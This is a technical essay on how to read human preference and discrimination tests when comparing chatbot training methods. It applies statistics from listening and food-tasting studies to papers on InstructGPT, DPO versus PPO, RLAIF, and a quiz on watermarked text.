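In the preference trials, listeners chose the recording they would prefer for everyday listening or answered "no preference". They chose a recording 68 per cent of the time. They tended to prefer MambAttention and the clean speech to MP-SENet, MeanFlowSE and StoRM. They could tell those last three apart but showed no clear preference among them.

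Listeners found MambAttention and MeanFlowSE the hardest pair to tell apart, but still showed a preference between them. They distinguished MeanFlowSE from StoRM more easily, yet picked a winner in only 51 per cent of trials and did not clearly favour either. The comparison is rough because the two pairs used different recordings, but it suggests that people can easily hear a difference without caring much about it, or care about one that is hard to hear.

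The finding of "no clear preference" does not rule out a moderate preference. Even if all 92 listeners finished every trial, each pair received only about 276 preference judgments. For MeanFlowSE and StoRM, that leaves about 141 decisive judgments, enough to reliably detect a win rate of 64 per cent. The experiment might well have missed a 60 to 40 preference.

Jepsen and Jensen describe the share of preference trials that were decisive, 68 per cent, as slightly below the share of triangle trials answered correctly, 70 per cent. But listeners who guess in a triangle trial are right a third of the time, and preference trials have no correct answer to guess. It is fairer to compare the 68 per cent with the 55 per cent who noticed a difference according to the simple noticer-and-guesser model. That comparison suggests that some listeners stated a preference without hearing a difference, as people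 do with identical potato chips. The model is too crude to estimate how many, and none of the ten pairs consisted of identical recordings, which would have provided a baseline.

### Whether to offer "no preference"

A "no preference" option can separate indifference from disagreement, which look the same if everyone has to choose. It can also make a test more sensitive, because forced guesses add noise. If 51 out of 100 listeners have a preference and split 34 to 17, chance would produce a split at least that uneven only two or three times in 100. If the other 49 had to guess, the total would be about 58 to 42, which chance would produce about 13 times in 100. Jepsen and Jensen cite earlier listening studies in which allowing ties tended to give more precise results.

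Forcing a choice has the same advantage as in a discrimination test, since it records slight preferences that a cautious listener would not volunteer. Forced choices are also simpler to analyse because each has only two possible outcomes.

Standards bodies have not settled on whether raters must choose a sample or may answer "no preference". ISO (2005) defines its paired comparison test as a forced choice, but raters in that test judge which sample has more of some attribute, so there is a correct answer. For preference tests, ASTM permits either format and requires a different analysis for each. Its guide for companies advertising test results has changed over time, according to Compusense's *Historical Developments in the ASTM Guide for Sensory Claim Substantiation*. Under the 1998 guide, interviewers asked for a choice and accepted "no preference" only from people who volunteered it. By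 2016 the guide recommended printing the option on the ballot.

Identical pairs are still needed when raters can answer "no preference". Food researchers call the share of people who state a preference between identical samples the "identicality norm", and it varies by type of product. A developer would have to measure it afresh for chatbot answers, and a small sample isn't enough if the analysis treats the norm as exact. Christensen and colleagues showed that an earlier test that treated it as exact gave too many false positives unless the norm came from a very large sample.

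### A quiz on watermarked text

The blogger Sean Goedecke's quiz in *Readers can't identify watermarked AI text* (August 2026) is the closest thing to a public discrimination test of chatbot text. Some people worry that watermarks, hidden statistical patterns in a model's word choices, make the writing worse. Goedecke had an open model, Qwen3-30B, write three answers to each of ten prompts, with one answer in each set watermarked. Readers had to find the watermarked answers, and guessing would average 3.33 out of ten.

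The first 278 people averaged 3.92 out of ten, and 51 of them scored exactly six, compared with the 16 or so expected from guessing. Goedecke found that the watermarked answer was option A in six of the ten questions, so anyone who always chose A scored six. After he reshuffled the answers, 73 people averaged 3.40. The average was later 3.44, with about 4,700 responses.

That is close to the 3.33 expected from guessing, but with so many responses, guessing would almost always give an average within 0.05 of that figure. Goedecke suggests that people were still pressing A, which would now earn a score of four. The figures support this explanation. If readers in the first version automatically chose A for about 22 per cent of their answers, that could account for how far they beat guessing. The same habit would produce an average of 3.48 in the reshuffled version, so the results can be explained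 without anyone having spotted a watermark.

How people chose their answers affects what the quiz can rule out. A reader who expected watermarks to spoil the writing might have picked the clumsiest answer. If everyone did this, the score of 3.44 would mean a d-prime of only 0.04, even if it were earned entirely by skill. But if readers picked the answer least like the other two, the same score would mean a d-prime of 0.34. If two texts differed that much in quality, people who all wanted the same thing would prefer the better one about 60 per cent of the time. The quiz is therefore much stronger evidence that watermarks don't make writing noticeably clumsier than that they make no noticeable difference.

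Readers seem to have used two strategies. In the Hacker News discussion *Guess which of these LLM outputs is watermarked*, posted by gfysfm, one person reported looking for odd jumps between common and rare words and scored three. Another noticed that two of the three answers often began with the same sentence, while the third had a word changed. That person chose the odd one each time and scored two.

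Other comments in the discussion raise doubts about how carefully people read. One person answered five questions and then pressed A until the end. Several thought there were only two options, and one of them discovered the third at question eight. Others gave up after one or two questions, so they never reached the score pages that Goedecke used to count results. The results therefore cover only people who chose to take the quiz and finished it, whether or not they read the answers.

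Given this audience, the quiz shows that casual readers without practice or feedback did not pick out these ten watermarked texts. It can't show what share of the public could, or whether a trained reader could. A few skilled readers would also be hard to distinguish from lucky guessers, because about 2 per cent of guessers score seven or more, which is more than 90 people out of 4,700. The commenters who reported a seven and an eight may therefore have been lucky, and would need to repeat their scores on new questions to show skill.

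The quiz also lacked a positive control, a question with a difference that any attentive reader would catch. *Hearing's Blind Spots* (Gupta, 2026) included one in a small ABX test of synthetic speech. In an ABX test, the listener hears samples A and B and then decides which matches a third sample, X. Gupta, the only listener, recognised crudely damaged speech six times out of six, so his ears and equipment were good enough to detect that kind of damage.

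The rest of Gupta's results show how little a few trials can establish. He deleted the quietest parts of the sound and listened six times at each level of deletion. He was right five times out of six with 30 per cent deleted, once with 50 per cent and five times with 75 per cent. Damage is unlikely to become inaudible and then audible again as it gets worse, so this pattern is probably due to chance. With six trials, only a perfect score is significant at the 5 per cent level. Gupta therefore draws no conclusion about how much of the sound can be deleted unnoticed.

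### The missing test of alignment methods

As of December 2026, no published triangle, tetrad or ABX test appears to have compared chatbot answers from models aligned in different ways. In the closest large experiment on text, people tried to tell a chatbot from a human. For *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) showed people a short story about something such as a lie or a misunderstanding, followed by one human and one AI response. Participants had to identify the AI's response in some trials and the human's in others. More than 3,800 people took part across two sets of studies, one with GPT-4 and one with GPT-5.

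| Question | D-prime, GPT-4 | D-prime, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Which response is the AI's? | 1.36 | 0.77 |
| Which response is the human's? | 1.10 | 0.27 |

Readers found GPT-5 harder than GPT-4 to tell from a human, but a simple statistical model that used features such as length, punctuation and typing errors still identified the source 92.5 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent for GPT-4. GPT-4's responses were noticeably longer than those written by people, and readers used this as a clue. GPT-5's responses were closer to human length, and readers made only modest use of the remaining clues.

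With GPT-5, d-prime was almost three times as high when people were asked to identify the AI's response as when they were asked to identify the human's, even though identifying one also identifies the other. The wording of a discrimination test on text can therefore greatly affect the result, and a low score on one question doesn't prove that readers would fail with another.

Software can also tell chatbots apart. In *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 named the right developer for 98 per cent of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but these models differ in far more than their alignment training. Models from one family are harder to separate. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), a classifier was 97.1 per cent accurate on five different chatbots but only 59.8 per cent accurate on four sizes of Qwen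 2.5, where guessing would give 25 per cent. Two versions of one model that differ only in their final training may be even more alike.

A discrimination test on two versions of a model that differ in training would help to explain a win rate near 50 per cent. If raters could find the odd answer well above chance, the even split would probably mean that they disagreed about which version was better or didn't care. If they failed, but did find the odd answer in a positive control, the change in training would probably be hard to notice on those prompts. Disagreement might be a reason for a developer to let users choose between the versions, but that would be pointless if nobody could tell them apart.

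Reading time may be one reason nobody has run this test. Each triangle trial in Jepsen and Jensen's experiment involves 12 seconds of audio, so all 2,541 trials took under nine hours of listening if nobody replayed a recording. If each trial instead had three 300-word answers, read at 240 words a minute, the same number of trials would take about 160 hours.

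## InstructGPT and DPO: a large difference and a small one

There are no discrimination tests of alignment methods, so the evidence that people can tell them apart comes from preference ratings. In 2022, OpenAI asked raters to compare InstructGPT, which it had trained with RLHF, with a model that had no alignment training, and the difference was clear. A year later, the paper that introduced DPO compared it with PPO, and raters found only a small difference. The models in both studies are long out of date, and later research has reversed some of the findings about DPO and PPO.

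### InstructGPT and the untuned GPT-3

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, started from GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained only to predict text. They trained it further with SFT and then RLHF with PPO to produce InstructGPT. Their raters were about 40 contractors who had passed a screening test that partly measured how often they agreed with the researchers. On prompts from OpenAI's customers, the contractors preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 85 per cent of the time, give or take 3 points. Both models had 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The contractors even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the full-sized GPT-3.

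A win rate of 85 per cent corresponds to a d-prime of about 1.5, which a study can detect reliably with only about 20 judgments. The reported margin of error implies that there were roughly 540 judgments. Chance could explain the result only if those 540 were equivalent to fewer than eight independent judgments, which is hard to believe however much they overlap.

The difference was easy to see because GPT-3 often didn't attempt the task. In one hand-picked example, a user asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece. GPT-3 replied with three more requests for stories, while InstructGPT wrote the story.

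When Ouyang and colleagues put a few examples of good behaviour at the start of GPT-3's prompt, InstructGPT's win rate against it fell from 85 to 71 per cent. In d-prime, the gap shrank from 1.5 to 0.8, so a better prompt closed nearly half of it without any further training.

The contractors agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time. Many had produced the examples and rankings used to train InstructGPT, so the model might just have learned their particular preferences. Ouyang and colleagues therefore hired a separate group who had contributed no training data and had not taken the screening test. These raters agreed slightly more often, 77.3 per cent of the time, and preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the contractors did.

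RLHF with plain PPO made the model worse at some standard language tests, such as reading comprehension and translation. Mixing in some of the original text-prediction training reversed much of the damage but hardly changed the same raters' preferences. So the study shows that people can tell a model with alignment training from one without it, but these raters largely missed a change in how that training was done.

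### The DPO paper's human study

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, trained models to summarise Reddit posts. The DPO and PPO models started from the same SFT model, which had 6 billion parameters. Most of the paper's results rely on GPT-4's judgments, and the human study was a check on whether those could replace people's. The raters were 25 volunteers, mostly Stanford computer science students, who each compared 25 pairs of summaries. The analysis excluded one volunteer who finished too late.

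Every comparison was against the PPO model at a temperature of 0. Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is. The model gives each possible next word a probability, and the software raises these probabilities to the power of 1/temperature and rescales them to add up to 1. Suppose two words have probabilities of 60 and 40 per cent. At a temperature of 1, the model picks them at those rates. At 0.25, the split becomes 84 to 16, and at 0 the model always picks the more likely word.

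| Opponent of PPO at temperature 0 | Judgments | Human win rate | 95% interval | GPT-4, simple prompt | GPT-4, concise prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO at temperature 0.25 | 272 | 58% | 52–64% | 47% | 54% |
| SFT at temperature 0.25 | 122 | 43% | 34–52% | 27% | 32% |
| PPO at temperature 1 | 199 | 17% | 12–22% | 13% | 12% |

The intervals treat every judgment as independent. For DPO, the standard error is √(0.58 × 0.42 ÷ 272), or 0.030, so the interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of 58 per cent runs from 52 to 64 per cent.

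But two people judged most of the DPO pairs, so the votes overlap. If their votes were independent, two raters who each chose DPO 58 per cent of the time would agree on 0.58² + 0.42², or 51.3 per cent, of pairs. They actually agreed on 65 per cent, which implies

correlation = (0.65 − 0.513) ÷ (1 − 0.513) = 0.28

About 125 pairs had two judgments and 25 had one, so the average judgment shared its pair with 0.91 others. This gives a design effect of 1 + 0.91 × 0.28 = 1.25, so the 272 judgments carry about as much information as 217 independent ones. The interval widens to 51–65 per cent. It still excludes an even split, and chance alone would produce a margin this large about 2 per cent of the time.

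The result is also fragile. Even if DPO's true win rate were 58 per cent, a repeat of the study would reach significance only about two times in three. And the calculation ignores any correlation between votes by the same person. The totals suggest that each volunteer judged only one of the three comparisons. The plan called for 300 judgments of DPO, 200 of PPO at temperature 1 and 125 of SFT, which is 12, 8 and 5 sets of 25, and the latecomer's absence removed exactly 25 judgments from the DPO comparison. If each volunteer did judge only one comparison, DPO's win depends on 11 people, and a correlation of just 0.03 among each person's votes would make it non-significant.

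The panel did not distinguish SFT from PPO, because the interval for SFT's win rate includes 50 per cent. With 122 judgments, the comparison could reliably detect a difference only if SFT's win rate was 35 per cent or lower, so it may have missed a real improvement from PPO. In the InstructGPT study, contractors preferred the RLHF model to the 175-billion-parameter SFT model 73 per cent of the time, with a margin of error of 2 points.

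GPT-4 did separate SFT from PPO, preferring SFT in only 27 or 32 per cent of comparisons, depending on the prompt. It did not separate DPO from PPO. It preferred DPO in 47 per cent of comparisons when the prompt asked only which summary was better, and in 54 per cent when the prompt also asked which was more concise. Rafailov and colleagues had added the request for concision because GPT-4 otherwise preferred longer, more repetitive summaries than people did. Its clearer verdict on SFT may therefore reflect a preference that the volunteers didn't share, rather than better judgement of quality.

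Volunteers chose "I can't tell" for only about 1 per cent of pairs. This reveals little about whether they noticed a difference in the rest, because the survey's instructions were to use that option "rarely, if at all".

The largest difference in the table is between PPO at temperature 1 and the same model at temperature 0. The temperature 1 summaries won only 17 per cent of the time, a d-prime of about 1.35, compared with 0.29 between DPO and PPO. An unlikely word can spoil a summary, and at temperature 1 the model has many chances to produce one. If each of 40 words has a 2 per cent chance of being a bad choice, more than half of all summaries will contain at least one bad word.

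The temperature comparison was a positive control, showing that raters could detect a large difference in this task. If each volunteer judged only one comparison, though, it doesn't show whether the five who compared SFT with PPO could detect one. The result also complicates the comparison of methods, because DPO's summaries were generated at a temperature of 0.25 and PPO's at 0. Rafailov and colleagues chose 0 because PPO did best there according to GPT-4, so the choice was not unfair to PPO. Still, part of the 58 per cent could come from the temperature settings rather than the training.

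### One checkpoint is a sample of one

Even a perfectly precise win rate would describe only the two models that the volunteers compared. Training uses random numbers to choose the order of the examples and some of the model's starting values. Developers set these numbers with a "seed", and a different seed produces a somewhat different model. Recruiting more volunteers therefore would not show how the two training methods usually compare.

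Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, made this point about BERT, an early language model that thousands of papers had studied through a single published checkpoint, or saved copy. Conclusions from one checkpoint apply to that model but not necessarily to the training procedure that produced it. Sellam and colleagues trained 25 new copies with different random seeds so that researchers could measure how much the results varied.

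For a comparison of two methods with one checkpoint each, the uncertainty has two parts:

variance of the win rate = variance between training runs + 0.25 ÷ number of independent judgments

Collecting more judgments shrinks only the second term. In the DPO study, that term corresponds to a standard deviation of 3.4 percentage points. If retraining the models would typically shift the win rate by another 2.3 points or more, the study does not show that DPO is better than PPO as a method. The study compared only one checkpoint of each, so its data can't show how large that shift would be.

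Studies that repeated their training give some idea of how much runs of the same method differ, though they measured scores on automatic tests rather than human preferences. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), researchers changed only the seed and found that the variance between training runs was about twice the variance due to the limited number of test questions. They had previously been reporting differences too small for their tests to resolve. *CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning, includes two runs of KTO, a relative of DPO, which scored 35.0 and 41.5 per cent on the same 200 questions at one level of difficulty. Two runs of SimPO, another relative, had identical overall scores.

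Sometimes the method matters much more than the seed. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), researchers trained a model to describe its own internal states, using five seeds. DPO improved on SFT by an average of 0.089 on their main score, with a standard deviation of only 0.010 between seeds. A single run would have given the right answer, but the researchers needed the other four to confirm that the result didn't depend on the seed.

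PPO runs can also fail outright. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, trained models on the same Reddit task with four seeds for each model size and reported the failed runs. They also listed more than 20 implementation details, several of which can spoil training if handled incorrectly. A comparison with a single PPO run could therefore make any rival method look good if that run was unlucky or badly configured.

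Human raters can compare several checkpoints of each method without making more judgments in total. Suppose retraining shifts the win rate with a standard deviation of 3 points, and a developer collects 300 independent judgments. Using them all on one pair of models gives a standard error of 4.2 points. Dividing them among five independently trained pairs reduces it to 3.2, but requires four more training runs of each method. That is a modest expense for a small model but can be prohibitive for a large one.

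### The dispute over DPO and PPO

Rafailov and colleagues concluded that DPO performed at least as well as PPO-based RLHF and was much simpler to use. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61 per cent of the time, and PPO's about 57 per cent. For dialogue, they had no strong PPO model to compare with. They tried a publicly available one but couldn't get it to outperform Pythia-2.8B, a model with no alignment training.

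Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, argued that such comparisons had used poorly tuned PPO. On a set of introductory programming problems, their SFT model solved 38.6 per cent. Training it with a basic version of PPO lowered this to 18.0 per cent. With three changes to PPO, including more examples per training step, the trained model solved 44.4 per cent. On dialogue, the same changes raised the score from a reward model only from 0.706 to 0.718.

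They then compared the methods on dialogue, with GPT-4 as judge. PPO won 42 per cent of the comparisons, DPO won 30 per cent and the rest were ties. Excluding ties, PPO won 58 per cent, the same share DPO had won against PPO with the human panel a year earlier. The tasks, models and judges were different, so the results don't contradict each other directly. But they show that a 58 per cent win for one pair of models is weak evidence about the methods in general.

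Xu and colleagues also identified a weakness in DPO itself. Suppose a model can give three answers, and the only training data is that people prefer the first to the second. DPO's objective is fully satisfied once the second answer has a probability of zero, however the rest of the probability is divided. The model could then give the third answer 90 per cent of the time, though nobody had rated it. PPO is less prone to this because the model generates its own answers during training and is penalised for drifting from the starting model. If the starting model never gave the third answer, PPO won't teach it to do so.

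This weakness and the size of DPO's disadvantage both depend on the training data. On a safety task, plain DPO produced safe answers 55.4 per cent of the time, compared with 99.5 per cent for PPO. Extra SFT on safe answers raised DPO's figure to 71.8 per cent. Repeated rounds of DPO on newly generated answers raised it to 99.9 per cent, although the resulting model's answers were less helpful than PPO's. Knowing which method was used therefore does little to predict how a model will behave unless the rest of the training is the same.

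Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) kept more of the training setup fixed in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They trained the same 13-billion-parameter model with both methods on each of five preference datasets and averaged its scores on 11 benchmarks. PPO scored higher on all five datasets, by an average of 0.7 points, so one lucky run is unlikely to explain the result. But the choice of dataset mattered more, with DPO's average ranging from 54.7 to 61.0. PPO was also 2.9 points better at coding and 2.5 points worse at truthfulness, differences that would largely cancel out in any overall judgment.

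The ranking of methods can also change with model size. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, carried out about 240 training runs and tested the models mainly on school-level maths problems. At 1.5 billion parameters, SimPO was the worst of five main methods, with 38.7 per cent correct. At 7 billion it was the best, with 85.8 per cent, ahead of DPO at 83.9 and SFT at 76.4. A software fault had made runs with different seeds identical, and Li reran only the smaller models after fixing it, so the 7-billion-parameter results are effectively from one run per method. SimPO's two-point lead over DPO could easily be due to the seed, but its nine-point lead over SFT probably isn't.

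Li also compared plain DPO with 19 variants, training each with five seeds. None was significantly better than DPO after correction for the 19 comparisons. This doesn't show that they were all equal. One variant, ORPO, averaged 4.1 points more than DPO but missed the corrected threshold because DPO's scores varied with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The choice of method made almost no difference outside the kind of problem the models had trained on. The gap between the best and worst of the five main methods fell from 19.3 points on that kind of problem to 0.5 on harder maths problems.

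As of 2026, neither DPO nor PPO is better in general. Srivastava and Aggarwal still report in their survey that DPO can match or exceed PPO on summarisation, which fairly describes the 2023 result. Carefully tuned PPO has since done slightly better in several comparisons, but nearly all of that evidence comes from benchmarks and AI judges.

### Newer comparisons with human raters

*TUR-DPO* (Abas, Daneshfar and colleagues, 2026) did use human raters. Two people judged 200 items in each domain, with a procedure for settling disagreements. They compared each method with a strong baseline model, not directly with the other methods.

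| Method | Win rate against the baseline, dialogue | Win rate against the baseline, Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 58.2% | 55.9% |
| DPO | 64.7% | 60.5% |
| PPO | 67.9% | 63.7% |

PPO is about 3 points ahead of DPO on both tasks, whereas DPO was ahead in 2023. But with 200 items per method, the 95 per cent interval for the difference on dialogue runs from about −6 to +12 points, if the verdicts on each method are independent. Using the same prompts for both methods could narrow the interval, but probably not enough to establish a 3-point lead.

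Thurstone's model predicts from these win rates that PPO would beat DPO in about 53 or 54 per cent of direct comparisons. Confirming a lead that small would take roughly 2,000 decisive judgments. Even this estimate may be too high, because the model overestimated a similar result that can be checked. Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT with a version of GPT-3 trained on FLAN, a collection of public language tasks. InstructGPT beat their SFT model 73.4 per cent of the time, and the FLAN model beat the SFT model 29.8 per cent of the time. Thurstone's model predicts from these rates that InstructGPT would beat the FLAN model 88 per cent of the time, but InstructGPT won 78 per cent of the direct comparisons.

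Other recent studies with human raters compare DPO with SFT or with variants of DPO. In *Enhancing Paraphrase Type Generation* (2025), people ranked paraphrases from four models in 260 sets. The SFT model came first in 33 per cent of sets, but the paper gives two figures for DPO, 49 and 40 per cent. DPO was clearly better than SFT if the higher figure is right, but the difference could easily be due to chance if the lower one is. The paper's significance test gives a very strong result, but it covers all four models at once, including one that came first only 6 per cent of the time, so it doesn't show whether DPO beat SFT.

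*LPOI* (2025) tested a DPO variant for models that answer questions about images. Three crowd workers judged each of 80 pairs and preferred the new variant to both plain DPO and a stronger competing method. A comparison based on 80 majority verdicts can reliably detect only win rates of about 68 per cent or more, so it would probably miss a small improvement.

The largest of these studies is *MaPPO* (2025), which tested a variant of DPO that adds prior knowledge to the training objective. Five raters judged answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and a majority preferred the variant's answer on 59.4 per cent of the prompts, with a margin of error of 3 points. The researchers counted one verdict per prompt, so repeated votes on the same answers didn't inflate the sample.

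When GPT-4.1 judged the same two training methods, it preferred the variant only 52.9 per cent of the time, with a 95 per cent interval of about 49 to 56. People may have noticed improvements that GPT-4.1 missed, but much of the gap could come from counting the majority vote of five raters, which exaggerates a small preference. If each rater independently had a 55 per cent chance of choosing the variant on every prompt, the variant would win the majority on 59 per cent of prompts. The individual preference could therefore be as low as 55 per cent, which is within GPT-4.1's interval.

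## AI feedback against human feedback: a 50 per cent result

DPO and PPO differ in how they learn from preferences. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF*, kept the learning method the same and varied whether the preferences came from an AI model or from people. Raters chose each of the two resulting models almost equally often. The researchers concluded that AI feedback is a viable alternative to human feedback, and many later papers cite the study for that claim.

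### The same pairs with different labels

Lee and colleagues used existing datasets in which people had compared pairs of answers. The three tasks were summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. For RLHF, they trained a reward model on the human labels. For RLAIF, they had PaLM 2 Large, then one of Google's biggest language models, label the same pairs, and trained a second reward model on its labels. They then used each reward model to train a copy of the same small SFT model.

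PaLM 2 judged every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. In 18 per cent of pairs it chose the same position both times, usually the first, so the researchers averaged the two judgments.

On summaries, PaLM 2's labels matched the human ones 78 per cent of the time, while human raters had agreed with one another on 73 to 77 per cent of pairs in the same dataset. The comparison probably overstates PaLM 2's reliability, because Lee and colleagues tested it only on pairs where the human rater had been confident, and those are probably easier. Still, the two models were trained on the same pairs with mostly the same labels, so any difference between them was likely to be small.

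Human raters then saw a prompt with answers from several models and ranked them from best to worst, without ties. Across the whole study there were about 2,000 such sets of answers, and three people ranked each one. The rankings gave these win rates:

| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| RLAIF against SFT | 71% | 63% |
| RLHF against SFT | 73% | 64% |
| RLAIF against RLHF | 50% | 52% |

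Agreement among the three raters, measured by Kendall's W, was between 0.6 and 0.7. W is 1 when all the raters give the same ranking, but with three raters it averages 0.33 even if they rank at random. The average correlation between two raters' rankings is (3W − 1) ÷ 2, or 0.40 to 0.55 here. The raters agreed moderately well, though less than a W of 0.7 might suggest.

### From "not significant" to "equally preferred"

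Lee and colleagues wrote that raters preferred RLAIF and RLHF equally, and explained in a footnote that the win rate was not significantly different from 50 per cent. By that definition, a split of 60 to 40 among 100 independent votes would also count as equal. In a smaller study, even wider splits could count as equal because they would not reach significance.

A claim of equality needs an equivalence margin, and the researchers did not set one. Without it, the most useful thing to know is which differences the data rule out. That depends on the number of judgments in each comparison, which the paper doesn't give. For three plausible numbers, the 95 per cent intervals would be:

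| Independent judgments | Summaries (50%) | Helpful dialogue (52%) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 45.6–54.4% | 47.6–56.4% |
| 1,000 | 46.9–53.1% | 48.9–55.1% |
| 2,000 | 47.8–52.2% | 49.8–54.2% |

Any of these would rule out a 60 per cent preference for either method, but none would rule out a preference of 52 per cent. The last row is too optimistic, because the 2,000 sets of answers had to cover all the tasks.

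One reported p-value allows a better estimate of the number of ratings. Lee and colleagues also trained a version of RLAIF with a much smaller AI labeller. It beat SFT 68 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for the main version, and they reported a p-value of 0.07 for the difference. In a two-sided test, a gap of 3 points gives that p-value if each comparison had about 1,500 ratings. That would fit 500 posts with three raters each, although rounding in the win rates allows anything from about 900 to 3,500 ratings.

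Three ratings of the same summaries are not independent. With a correlation of 0.40 to 0.55, the design effect is between 1.8 and 2.1, so 1,500 ratings carry as much information as roughly 700 to 830 independent ones. If the comparison of RLAIF with RLHF also had about 1,500 ratings, the interval for summaries runs from about 46.5 to 53.5 per cent. It could be a little narrower, because raters probably agreed less when comparing RLAIF with RLHF than when comparing either with SFT. A study of this size would detect a true win rate of 55 per cent about four times in five, but one of 52 per cent only about one time in five.

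The result for helpful dialogue is probably no more precise. The test set contained only about a third of roughly 2,000 conversations, so even if three people had rated each one, the interval would extend about 3 points either side of 52 per cent.

Whether this result is precise enough depends on the decision. Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost $0.06 and a human label $0.67. A developer who would accept a 45 per cent win rate to save nine-tenths of the labelling cost could reasonably switch to AI labels on this evidence, but the result is too imprecise for a developer who needs the two methods to be within 2 points of each other.

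### What the raters were able to detect

The comparisons with SFT served as a positive control. The same raters clearly preferred both trained models to SFT, so careless reading or an impossible task can't explain the even split between RLAIF and RLHF. But detecting a 71 per cent win rate takes only about 60 independent judgments, and a panel that finds a difference of that size may still miss a much smaller one.

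Better support comes from an experiment in which Lee and colleagues trained two RLAIF models that differed only in the instructions given to the AI labeller. One set of instructions asked which summary was better, while the other described what makes a good summary and asked for reasoning first. The detailed instructions raised the labeller's agreement with people from 76.1 to 78.0 per cent. Raters preferred the model trained with them 59 per cent of the time, a significant difference. If replacing human labels with AI ones had done as much harm as using the cruder instructions, the raters would very probably have noticed.

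The same experiment is a reason not to make much of the 2-point gap between RLAIF (71 per cent) and RLHF (73 per cent). The model with detailed instructions beat SFT 67 per cent of the time, although it seems to have been trained the same way as the model that scored 71. This 4-point difference may come from the raters, the posts or the training run, but it is twice the gap between the two methods.

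Lee and colleagues also read the summaries themselves and found that the two models often wrote similar ones, which makes it less likely that the even split hides strong, opposite preferences. But the RLHF model seemed more likely to invent details, such as giving the writer's age as 20 when the post didn't mention it, and the RLAIF model sometimes wrote less fluently, with run-on sentences. If some raters disliked the invented details and others disliked the clumsy writing, their preferences could have cancelled out.

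A test on 70 examples found no significant difference, but it could have detected only a very large one. With 70 summaries from each model, if the RLAIF model invented something in 10 per cent of its summaries, the RLHF model would have had to do so in about 32 per cent for the test to detect the difference reliably. The test therefore neither confirms nor refutes the researchers' impressions.

### Correcting for length

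Both trained models wrote longer summaries than the SFT model, averaging 164 characters for RLAIF and 161 for RLHF, against 132 for SFT. To estimate how much this helped them, Lee and colleagues fitted a logistic regression for each comparison:

log-odds of beating SFT = a + b × (length of the trained model's summary ÷ length of the SFT summary)

They then used this equation to predict the win rates for summaries of equal length. RLAIF's win rate against SFT fell from 71 to 59 per cent and RLHF's from 73 to 61. More than half of each margin over 50 per cent was therefore associated with length.

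Both methods lost 12 points, so the length correction hardly affects the comparison between them. It does weaken the positive control, because the clear difference that raters saw was partly one of length. In the direct comparison, the correction lowered RLAIF's win rate from 50 to 47 per cent, which is still consistent with chance.

The corrected figures are rough. In a separate experiment on combining human and AI labels, RLHF beat SFT 74 per cent of the time, and the correction lowered this only to 67 per cent, although it had lowered a nearly identical RLHF win rate to 61. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the method is imperfect and suggest training the models to write summaries of similar length, so that no correction is needed.

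It is also unclear what a correction for length should remove, since a longer summary often contains more of the post and readers may prefer it for that reason. In one of the paper's examples, a teenager's mother wants him to return a computer. The SFT summary leaves out what he paid, while the longer ones include it. But the RLAIF summary gives the computer's price as 7,000 kr, when the post gives 5,000 for the computer and about 2,000 for a monitor. Extra length can add useful details or mistakes, and the regression doesn't distinguish between them.

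### Rating answers one at a time

For harmless dialogue, raters judged each answer separately as harmless or harmful instead of ranking the answers, because Lee and colleagues had found that many were equally safe and therefore hard to rank. Raters judged 88 per cent of the RLAIF model's answers harmless, compared with 76 per cent for RLHF and 64 per cent for SFT. RLAIF's lead over RLHF was statistically significant.

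A forced choice would have made this difference look smaller. Suppose raters had to pick the safer of two answers and guessed whenever both were harmless or both harmful. The win rate would then be

50 per cent + half the difference in harmless rates = 50 + (88 − 76) ÷ 2 = 56 per cent

Detecting a 56 per cent win rate with 90 per cent power takes about 730 independent judgments. Detecting a difference between harmless rates of 88 and 76 per cent takes about 210 answers from each model, or 420 ratings in all. Rating each model's answers separately also shows how often they are harmful. The RLHF model gave a harmful answer 24 per cent of the time, twice as often as the RLAIF model. The win rate would also be 56 per cent if the harmful shares were 12 and 0 per cent, or 62 and 50 per cent.

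The study can't establish that single ratings detected a difference that preference comparisons had missed, because the task changed along with the question. The harmless-dialogue models learned from different preference data than the models for summaries and helpful dialogue, and the paper has no preference ratings for them. AI labels may simply work better for safety than for summaries.

The harmless rate also has a weakness, because a model could score 100 per cent by refusing every request. Raters judged only harm, so the RLAIF model's 88 per cent doesn't show whether its answers were still useful. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes later work in which basic RLAIF made answers less harmful but sometimes less correct.

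Rating two answers separately can give a different result from comparing them directly. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) collected both kinds of feedback and found that they conflicted for 60 per cent of pairs, whether the rater was a person or an AI model. Random two-way choices would conflict only half the time, so the figure presumably includes pairs that scored equally but had a winner when compared directly. The choice of format also affected which trained model looked better.

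### Different questions about the same summaries

In *Model-based Preference Optimization in Abstractive Summarization without Human Feedback*, Choi, Chae and colleagues (2024) asked raters which of two Reddit summaries was better, along with two other questions. One summary in each pair came from a model trained with DPO on human preferences. The other came from a model trained with DPO without human labels or an AI judge, using data that treated the SFT model's most probable summaries as preferred and highly random summaries as rejected. Ten students each judged ten pairs, and the model trained without human feedback won 51 of the 100.

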